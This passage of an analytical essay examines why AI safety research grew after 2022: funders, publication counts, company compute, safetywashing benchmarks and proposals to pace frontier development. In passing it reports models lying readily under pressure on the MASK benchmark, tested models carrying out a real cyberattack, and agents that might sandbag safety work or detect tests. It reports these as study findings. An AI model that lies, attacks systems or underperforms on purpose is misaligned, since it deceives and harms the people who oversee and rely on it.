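The two definitions agree on barely a quarter of these papers, but neither is wrong. Someone who wants self-driving cars to cope with fog will prefer the broad one, and someone worried about losing control of very capable systems will prefer the narrow one.

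The broadest counts show much less change in safety's share of AI research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* used keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety. The number of these papers at six conferences rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but their share at the general conferences has stayed at about 8 per cent. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covered the whole English-language AI literature and used a very broad definition of safety. It found that the number of safety articles grew by 312 per cent between 2018 and 2023, but that they still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. These data end before the steepest part of the rise.

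The flat 8 per cent could mean that researchers who had always worked on making AI trustworthy only moved from older problems to newer ones, or renamed their old work. But the keywords seem to miss a lot of recent work, so the total share of such work may have risen. In 2025 Stanford HAI found 641 papers on security and safety at six conferences, whereas *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a narrower definition and found 744 safety papers at only three of them. Some of the missing papers may be in the transparency category, and others may use words that were not on the list.

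### Relabelling and short moves

Relabelling cannot account for most of the growth in the narrow counts. Even if half of the safety papers in 2026 were old work under a new label, and none were in 2019, the share would still have risen more than twelvefold. People did not simply rename their ethics papers either, because ethics kept a 5 to 7 per cent share in Silva's count while safety grew.

A subtler change, in which researchers move to a closely related problem, probably matters more. Silva's rules class a paper on fooling an image classifier as reliability and a paper on fooling a chatbot as safety. A researcher who has spent years on the first problem can take up the second with much the same mathematics. The subject does change, since chatbots fail in ways that image classifiers don't, but the move takes little effort. Safety would therefore have gained papers when machine learning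 turned to language models even if nobody's concerns had changed.

Finding out how common this was would require tracing the authors' earlier papers, as Hill and colleagues did for COVID-19. An easier first test is whether the reliability class shrank as the safety class grew.

The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier collection, tried to define the field by its motives. When a reader suggested some well-known papers on robustness, its compilers replied that they might leave these out, because they thought the work would have happened even if nobody had been worried about the safety of very powerful AI. A funder who wants to know what its money changed should also ask whether the work in each paper would have happened anyway, though the answer is rarely in the abstract.

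### What the funders paid for

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Later that year it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and about $1.2 million came from Open Philanthropy, which soon became by far the largest donor in the field. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety research reached $43 million in 2017, although $30 million of that went to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, in a single grant. Open Philanthropy's spending in this area peaked at about $82 million in 2021.

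Much of this was field-building. Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million in 2016 to help start Stuart Russell's centre for safety research at Berkeley, and $55 million in 2019 to found CSET, the Georgetown policy centre. Between 2021 and 2023, it gave about $25 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. Training programmes came later. The best known is MATS, which began in late 2021 and places newcomers with experienced safety researchers for a few months.

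The field also lost a funder suddenly when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund, which depended on the exchange's fortune, had given at least $18.7 million to AI safety that year, and some recipients had to return their grants. The number of safety papers at the three conferences still doubled in 2023 and more than tripled in 2024. The field was evidently not relying on this one fund, though other donors may have filled some of the gap, and nobody knows how fast the field would have grown with the money.

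Governments arrived in 2023, when Britain set aside £100 million for what became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. These are the latest figures for some of the main funders:

| Funder | Budget or spending |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | About $50 million on technical safety in 2024, and a $40 million call for proposals in 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million in 2025, and $20–40 million planned for 2026, not all for AI |
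| UK AI Security Institute | About £50 million a year |
| ARIA, a British research agency | £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million over four years |

Adding up the figures in the table would be a mistake, because some are budgets that governments have announced but not yet spent, and government institutes use much of their money to test AI models and advise ministers. The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

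### Why the jump came in 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Researchers had already submitted papers for ICLR 2023, and those writing for the other two conferences of 2023 had at most six months to react. The 2024 conferences were the first for which everyone had time to start a project after seeing ChatGPT, and safety's share nearly tripled that year. Safety preprints, which need no review, began to rise a year earlier, doubling between 2022 and 2023.

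The chatbots gave researchers real systems to study. Before 2022, a paper on an AI system that misleads its users or helps someone make a weapon usually had to be theoretical or use a toy example. Afterwards, a student could spend an afternoon trying to make a real system do these things. Meta and other companies also released models that anyone could download and examine internally, so university groups didn't need to train their own.

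Philanthropy fits the timing less well. Open Philanthropy had been funding the subject for seven years by 2022, and safety was still only 1 per cent of the papers. Its record spending in 2021 could have contributed to the jump, since a doctoral student who started that year would have been publishing by 2024. Most of the government money came too late to contribute. The sums were also small for such a large change. By Myers's estimate for biomedical research, getting 200 laboratories to change topic even slightly would cost about $200 million a year, roughly twice what Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave in 2021. Costs in AI may be different, but most of the researchers who moved into safety probably had reasons other than grants.

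*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) examined five large AI conferences from 2017 to 2025 and found that topics there typically change abruptly. Machine learning researchers seem to move quickly whenever a new system makes a subject interesting, so the sudden rise of AI safety is not a sign of steering either.

Companies hired safety researchers, but the papers they publish account for only a small part of the growth. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found authors from Google DeepMind on 107 safety papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. Even if no paper is counted twice, these are only a tenth of the total. The companies' indirect effect may be larger, because students who hope for a well-paid job at one of them have a good reason to choose a topic the companies care about, but no one seems to have measured this.

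Prestige may also have helped sustain the growth. The essay *You should go to ML conferences* counted about a third of the best papers at one ICML conference as relevant to safety or alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The study of scientific prizes suggests that awards attract researchers, so these may bring in more people. But awards can't explain how the growth began, because someone had to write the winning papers first.

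### Five of nine, and 150 of 954

The second stage of *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* provides the strongest evidence on who did the work. It searched the safety papers for affiliations with, or acknowledgements of, a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including the big AI companies. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a group on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, excluding 45 papers whose text was unavailable. The number of papers without a link rose from four to 804.

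A supporter of the funders could argue that their declining share is what a foundation hopes for when it builds a field. The first researchers needed funding to work out which problems were worth studying and to train the first students. Once the subject was respectable, university groups with ordinary funding took it up, which reduced the original funders' share. If that share had stayed above half, it would suggest that few others were interested.

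A sceptic can explain the same figures just as easily. In this account, the early grants paid for a few papers that hardly anyone needed. Then chatbots appeared and visibly misbehaved, and hundreds of researchers who had never heard of Open Philanthropy began to work on the problem, so the funded share fell. The figures fit both accounts because an acknowledgement shows who paid for a paper, but not where its authors got the idea.

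Data on citations and supervisors could help decide between the two accounts. If the newcomers' papers mostly build on work that the early funders supported, or if many newcomers had supervisors who came through the funded groups, the supporter's account becomes more convincing. The sceptic's account becomes more convincing if the papers mostly cite older research on robustness and language. The makers of the count suggest studying citations for this kind of purpose, and their data are public.

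Even a sceptic has to accept that the linked papers alone would have raised safety's share from 0.2 to 1.3 per cent, because they rose 30-fold while the rest of machine learning grew about fourfold. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers across all years, compared with ten for the next philanthropic funder. MATS led 48 papers, more than Google DeepMind. These counts are probably too low, because the search missed about a tenth of affiliations and could not identify researchers who had trained at MATS and later joined a university. But some of the 150 papers came from companies that would have needed safety research anyway, so they can't all be credited to philanthropy.

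The newcomers' goals may also differ from the funders'. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, and its author thinks that most were written to advance academic careers and do little to prevent a catastrophe. This is a newcomer's impression, not a measurement, but if it is even partly right, the funders got less of what they wanted than a rise in the number of papers would suggest.

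### What grew and what stayed rare

Some safety topics have hundreds of conference papers and others almost none. These are the totals for the three conferences from 2019 to 2026:

| Topic | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---:|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people want | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
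| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and answers | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Help people supervise systems more capable than they are | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether models could help with, say, cyberattacks | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | Look for models that hide their aims | 34 |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of ideal agents | 27 |
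| Control | Limit the harm a model could do even if it tried | 9 |
| Model organisms | Build models with a known fault in order to study it | 5 |
| Biorisk | Study how AI could contribute to biological threats | 3 |

The mix of topics in AI safety research has changed quickly. In Silva's count, interpretability and related work fell from 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. The early figures rest on only 34 papers and depend on how safety is defined. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports adversarial robustness as the largest topic between 2020 and 2022, probably because it counts some work that Silva puts under reliability. In both counts, most of the recent growth is in work on language models.

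Agent foundations, by contrast, shrank from 18 per cent of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to less than 1 per cent in 2025. It had been a large part of the field when the main centres were small institutes of philosophers and mathematicians. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered it, gave up most technical research in 2024 to concentrate on communication and policy.

A topic can also stop being seen as safety research once it is widely adopted. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They presented the method partly as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. Companies later used it to turn language models into helpful chatbots, and the number of preprints on this and similar methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Most of the people writing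 these preprints probably think of the work as ordinary engineering. If safety funders deserve some credit for the method, they also helped create the chatbots that made the field grow, so it is hard to treat philanthropy and chatbots as rival explanations for that growth.

Topics with more funding have not always produced more papers. Interpretability has the most papers, though grants specifically for it totaled only about $1 million. Some general grants also supported it, and much of the early work was done at OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies may deserve more credit for this topic than foundations do. Evaluations received nearly $100 million, almost all of it in 2024 and 2025, but there are few conference papers on dangerous capabilities. The money is recent, and much of it went to government institutes, whose staff need conference papers less than academics do.

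A topic with only nine conference papers may be active elsewhere, because conferences show which problems have attracted academics. People who study control or scheming often work at companies and non-profits, and they can post a report online and reach everyone they care about the same day. Silva found that only 11 per cent of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, and that none names Black communities. This is partly because the definitions put most papers on bias in the ethics class, but Silva also found that just three of 254 papers on racial harm described it as a safety problem.

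Alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards would probably have grown without philanthropy, because a company that sells a chatbot has to stop it from insulting customers or explaining how to make explosives. It is much less likely that many people would have studied scheming, control, model organisms or agent foundations without philanthropy, since this work came largely from people already worried about losing control of advanced AI. These four topics account for 75 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, or about 3 per cent.

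## Can safety research be made to grow faster than capability research?

The number of safety papers at the main conferences has grown, which shows that many researchers will take up the subject. This isn't evidence that safety research is catching up with capability research, because companies do most of the leading capability research and publish only part of it. The methods that funders and editors use to influence academics have little effect on these companies, which don't apply for grants and can sell a model whether or not a conference accepts a paper about it.

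Safety research can also double and still fall further behind if capability research triples over the same years. That isn't necessarily bad if safety researchers have a fixed list of questions to answer, because the extra work helps however fast capability research grows. It is bad if every new generation of models brings new dangers, because safety researchers then have to keep up with them.

### Safety budgets and company budgets

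Few AI companies publish full accounts. Investors told the press that OpenAI took in $6.7 billion from April to June 2026 and made an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Yicai. Those figures imply that OpenAI spent about $19 billion in those three months. The research group Epoch AI has estimated how much OpenAI spent in an earlier year on computing power for research alone.

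| Spending | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Coefficient Giving on technical AI safety, 2024 | $50 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes, 2025 | $35 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, per year | about $65 million |
| OpenAI on computing power for research, 2024 | about $5 billion |
| OpenAI on everything, April–June 2026 | about $19 billion |

The three safety budgets together would have covered about 17 hours of OpenAI's spending at its spring 2026 rate. This exaggerates the gap, since the $19 billion includes the cost of running ChatGPT for its users. The 2024 figures are a fairer comparison, and they still differ by a factor of 100. That isn't the ratio of capability to safety research, because OpenAI used some of its computing power for safety, but the gap is too large for a foundation to change the balance by outspending the companies. OpenAI's costs rose by about $4 billion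 in a single quarter, 80 times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety in all of 2024.

The same companies have created a new group of potential donors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on these and other causes.

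Any estimate of how much of this will reach safety research is a guess. Suppose Anthropic's founders own a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion and give 80 per cent of that stake to foundations, which then spend 5 per cent a year, or $4 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get $400 million a year, eight times Coefficient Giving's 2024 figure. The donations would grow with the value of AI companies, so safety funding would tend to rise when capability research did well. But donors whose wealth depends on those companies may be reluctant to pay for research that could lead a company to hold back a profitable model.

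### When a subsidy has a lasting effect

Economists have a theory of when money can permanently change the direction of research. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) treats the direction as something companies choose for profit. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues applied the theory to energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, companies keep improving dirty technologies partly because past improvements give engineers more to build on. A temporary subsidy for clean research can end this if clean technology is a good enough substitute for dirty technology. After some years of progress, clean research becomes the better investment even without the subsidy.

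In its simplest form, a company compares projects by this sum:

value of a project = chance of success × profit from success + subsidy

Past progress enters through the chance of success. Suppose a capability project has a 50 per cent chance of earning $10 million, so it is worth $5 million. A safety project would earn $8 million, but the field is young and the chance is only 20 per cent, so it is worth $1.6 million. A subsidy of $4 million raises that to $5.6 million, and the company chooses safety. Each year of safety work then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, as people build tools and learn what fails. What happens when the subsidy ends depends on what has changed:

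| When the subsidy ends | Safety project | Capability project | Company's choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| After three years | $4.0 million | $5.0 million | Capability |
| After five years | $5.6 million | $5.0 million | Safety |
| After three years, and a new law makes success in safety worth $12 million | $6.0 million | $5.0 million | Safety |
| After five years, and success in capability is now worth $20 million | $5.6 million | $10.0 million | Capability |

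A company given a three-year subsidy does safety research for three years, then goes back to what it did before. Two more years of progress, or a law that made safety more profitable, would have kept it in safety research. Neither would be enough if capability research became twice as valuable in the meantime. This is a real danger in AI, where revenue from the most advanced models grew by more than 400 per cent in a year, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

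The example is oversimplified, since real companies run both kinds of project and researchers have their own preferences. But there is evidence for both parts of the theory. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied patents in the car industry and found that companies facing higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Companies also tended to keep inventing in the area they had worked in before.

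Safety differs from clean energy because clean power replaces dirty power, whereas customers often want safety and capability in the same product. A business that hires an AI agent to do its accounts wants one that can do the job and won't delete the records. When two things are only useful together, the theory predicts that effort will go towards the one that lags behind, because improving it adds the most value. Casper and Mindermann call doubts about agents' reliability and security a barrier to adoption, which supports this prediction. If it holds, companies will pay for a good deal of safety research without any subsidy.

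Companies have a commercial reason to prevent failures that hurt their customers, but they earn little by preventing harm to strangers, such as a pandemic started with a chatbot's help, unless the law makes them pay for the damage. Funders therefore have the strongest reason to support research on harms of this second kind, including the loss of control over very capable systems.

### Learning from human feedback

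The method of training AI systems from people's judgements, which began partly as safety research in 2017, shows how difficult it can be to separate safety from capability. A person looks at two things the system has done, A and B, and says which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each one a score *r* that fits these choices:

chance that the person prefers A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

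If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The main system then trains to get high scores from the reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without having to define one. It took about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

In 2022 OpenAI applied the method, which came from the safety literature, to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. ChatGPT appeared later that year, and the investment rush that followed paid for far more capability research than safety research.

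Some people in the field therefore regard the method as a mistake by safety researchers. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, defended the method in 2023, arguing that companies would soon have found other ways to make language models useful, so holding it back would mostly have delayed progress and made it more sudden. No one can test this, but it is plausible because companies were already training models on examples of good answers, which achieves part of the same effect.

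Research that advances both safety and capability can still raise the ratio of safety to capability. Suppose safety knowledge stands at 10 on some scale and capability at 100. A project that adds 1 to safety and 5 to capability raises the ratio from 10 to 10.5 per cent, even though most of its effect is on capability. If it adds 12 to capability instead, the ratio falls to 9.8 per cent. Nobody can measure these amounts, but the example shows that a useful side effect on products isn't enough reason to reject a project. A project lowers the ratio only if it increases capability by a larger percentage than it increases safety.

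### The case for safety that pays

The opposite view is that safety research gets used because it overlaps with capability research. Every major developer adopted learning from human feedback without a law or a grant, because it made better products. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes this the basis of Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". A company that publishes a good safety method makes it easy for rivals to copy. He also asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

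Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he gives no figures. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic encourages rivals to race on capability as well as on safety, and that this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standard of safety is far too low.

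The profit motive probably gives companies good reason to develop safety methods that improve a product, but little reason to develop those that only add costs, such as monitoring. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had expanded its checks on its most capable models during training and testing, and aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated, as quoted by 刘, that the checks used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity they covered. A rival that skipped them could use that computing power to improve capability.

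### Safety scores that rise with capability

Overlap also makes it harder to tell whether safety research is succeeding. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* by collecting language models' results on common tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. They used principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to a single number for general ability, which captured about three quarters of the variation between models. They then calculated how strongly this number correlated with the models' scores on a range of safety benchmarks.

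Many of the safety tests largely measured general ability. For well-known tests of moral judgement and truthfulness, the correlation was around 0.8, where 1 means that the two scores rank models identically. A company could therefore improve its results on these tests by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such an improvement as progress in safety. Scores on tests of social bias and of resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's rules) were much less closely correlated with general ability. On a test of dangerous knowledge, more capable models did worse, because they knew more about making weapons.

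Small choices in scoring can change whether a safety measure appears to track general ability. The Brier score tests whether a model knows how likely it is to be right, but it also rewards correct answers. Models' Brier scores improved strongly with general ability, while their scores on a measure of calibration error alone did not.

In 2025 several of the same researchers built the MASK benchmark to avoid the problem. Most "truthfulness" benchmarks give credit for knowing facts. With MASK, researchers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes. They then pressure it to say something else, for instance by giving it the role of a company's press officer, and check whether the two statements agree. Larger models were more accurate about the facts but no more honest, and many leading models lied readily. So researchers can design a safety test that doesn't simply reward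 capability.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. The companies with the most capable models also employ the most safety researchers, so both scores could rise together even if safety work caused all of the improvement in safety. And if a danger does shrink as models become more capable, that is good news. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark measures anything important, since a test of something trivial could have one. Measuring the correlation is most useful for deciding what to fund, because a funder has little reason to pay for progress that the next model will bring anyway.

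### What companies set aside for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of controlling AI systems much cleverer than people, and pledged it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

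OpenAI promised safety research a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023. Even if it had kept the promise, safety's share would have shrunk as the company's computing power grew. If that power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 per cent of the total.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and appears in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Comparable figures from other companies are hard to find. The estimate covers only one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. It may also understate the effort, because theoretical work and reading what a model has written take people many hours but need little computing power.

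Six per cent is far below the share that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for in *Science* in 2024. They argued that companies and public funders should put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Small changes inside a company would still matter a great deal to the field. If a company spends $5 billion a year on computing power for research, as OpenAI did in 2024, moving one percentage point of that to safety would provide $50 million, as much as Coefficient Giving's whole budget for technical safety that year.

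A rule requiring companies to spend a set share on safety would need to define safety work strictly. Otherwise, a company told to spend a third could reach the target by counting the work of making its chatbot polite and helpful. Outsiders would also need to see the records. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data and have them monitor figures like these, which would make its share more credible than OpenAI's pledge was.

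### Rules, lawsuits and customers

Outside pressure has changed companies' written policies and, more recently, some of their practices. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These frameworks describe what a company will do if its models become dangerous in particular ways. Most were voluntary, but a few governments have begun to make parts of them compulsory. California, for example, has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

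Unlike many of the NeurIPS impact statements, which were empty, OpenAI's framework seems to have affected the company's research in August 2026. A month earlier, models that OpenAI was testing had carried out a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons for concern both this incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

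The attack and the warning about Astra came within weeks of each other, so we can't tell how much the written rule contributed. Some readers suspected that the announcement was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders could not easily check. One reason to take it at face value is that OpenAI slowed down while investors were complaining that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's.

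Lawsuits work more slowly and push companies towards a narrower kind of safety. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls within weeks. Such cases give companies a reason to study harm to their users, but less reason to study the worst risks, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If an accident caused $10 trillion of damage and the company was worth $1 trillion, its owners wouldn't pay for the other $9 trillion. Amodei and Mowshowitz, who disagree about many things, both want to keep liability but think it is insufficient without regulation.

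Customers have probably done the most to improve everyday reliability, since they can refuse to buy an agent that makes expensive mistakes. But they have no special reason to ask how a model behaved in training, or whether it would help a stranger plan an attack.

### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers and governments have also tried to agree on which safety problems to study first. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in July, came out of a conference that Singapore organised in May to encourage investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with capability. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including some from Chinese and American companies. Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, its lead writers, divide the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures. The last part has its own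 heading for the first time, because misuse and accidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't working.

Its specific priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect them, safeguards that users can't remove from freely downloadable models, and ways to check one AI system's supervision of another. The case for cooperation is that rivals can share much of this research while giving up little competitive advantage.

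The document carries no money or penalties, so it resembles the Royal Society's list of neglected subjects that Polanyi saw universities ignore in 1946. Unlike that list, it has some contributors who work for organisations that decide how to spend research money, and it shows young researchers choosing a topic what experts in many countries consider important. It is too early to tell whether anyone has changed a budget because of it, and no one seems to have studied whether the 2025 edition had that effect.

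Casper and Mindermann doubt that better research is enough. They write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that companies need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. For example, they think the science of dealing with images of child abuse is fairly mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. More papers on a problem like that would do little to make AI safer, even though they would increase safety's share of research.

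### Moving computing power instead of people

AI systems that do research can change subject much more easily than scientists can, because they have no careers to protect and a company can reassign them within a day. In Anthropic's July snapshot, AI-driven research and development already used about 12 per cent of the company's research computing, though the figure doesn't separate out safety work.

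A company could therefore double its safety research much faster than it could hire and train people to do it. It would mainly give up the capability research that the same chips could have done. Outside funders could also pay for AI systems to research a neglected problem without first persuading scientists to take it up. But a company could quickly move the chips back to capability research. OpenAI had restarted some of its training by the time it announced the August pause. A doctoral student who has spent five years on safety is more likely to keep working on it.

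Automation may also favour capability research even if both sides get equal computing power. AI agents do best when a computer can score the result, much as DARPA's speech researchers improved quickly once they had a fixed way to measure errors. Capability researchers have many such scores, but it is much harder to score research on whether a model is hiding its aims. An agent that can't be trusted may also do safety research badly on purpose, so trained people, who are already in short supply, have to check its work. I know of no study that measures which kind of research automation has sped up more.

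### Calls to pause

Slowing capability research would also change the balance, even if safety research stayed the same size. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company stopped. The scientists who halted recombinant DNA work in 1974 were limiting their own experiments as well as other people's, whereas most signatories of the AI letter did not run the training they wanted to stop. Elon Musk, a signatory who might have led by example, announced a new AI company a few months later.

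In October 2025, the institute issued a statement calling instead for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Scientists set similar conditions for gene-edited babies in 2015. Both sets of conditions share a weakness, since nobody has the job of deciding when they have been met.

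Since then some company leaders have come to favour slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models. Now, Amodei writes, the models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This answers one good objection to a pause. Safety research grew after 2022 largely because researchers had chatbots to study, so an earlier pause might have slowed both safety and capability research.

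Capability research still meets few of the five conditions under which scientists' restraint has tended to hold. Only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, but there is a great deal of money in training them and no agreed point at which to stop.

### A limit based on prediction

OpenAI proposed a way of drawing such a line on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training:

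perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct words)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the correct words. If it gave three correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it also falls when a company finds a more efficient way to train. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes with approval that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures even though they help competitors see where it stands.

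Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out:

- Loss misses what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and scored 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
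- A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable.
- Companies that could not improve the first stage would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

The theory of directed technical change would predict the effect described in the third objection, since a limit on one route to profit makes the others more attractive. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure, particularly if a model can tell when someone is testing it.

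Better measurement would not settle who enforces the limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI named no first threshold, inspector or penalty. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's earlier plan, arguing that companies competing for customers and investors should not set their own pace. Amodei partly agrees. He wants outside evaluators inside every leading company and government support for coordination, some forms of which may be illegal without that support.

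Companies have taken some steps alone. Anthropic announced on the day of OpenAI's proposal that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This could cost it sales, but a pause in releases doesn't by itself stop a company from training new models or using them in its own research.

### Government control over releases

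The same limitation applies to the US government's actions in 2026. In June the government issued an executive order asking companies to give it access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice.

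These events show that a government can act within days to stop a powerful company from selling a model, but they are weak evidence that it can redirect research. A delay of 19 days hardly changes the profit a company expects from a better model, and the company can keep improving the model in the meantime. If companies expected year-long delays for models they could not show to be safe, they would have a strong reason to pay for more safety research, because they could not earn anything from capability research without it.

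Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would act on research more directly, with a speed limit to prevent AI systems from taking over the development of their successors. Evaluators working inside the companies could check compliance. The law would also restrict the automated safety research that might otherwise use the extra time, unless lawmakers found a way to exempt it. An exemption would give companies a new reason to call their work safety research.
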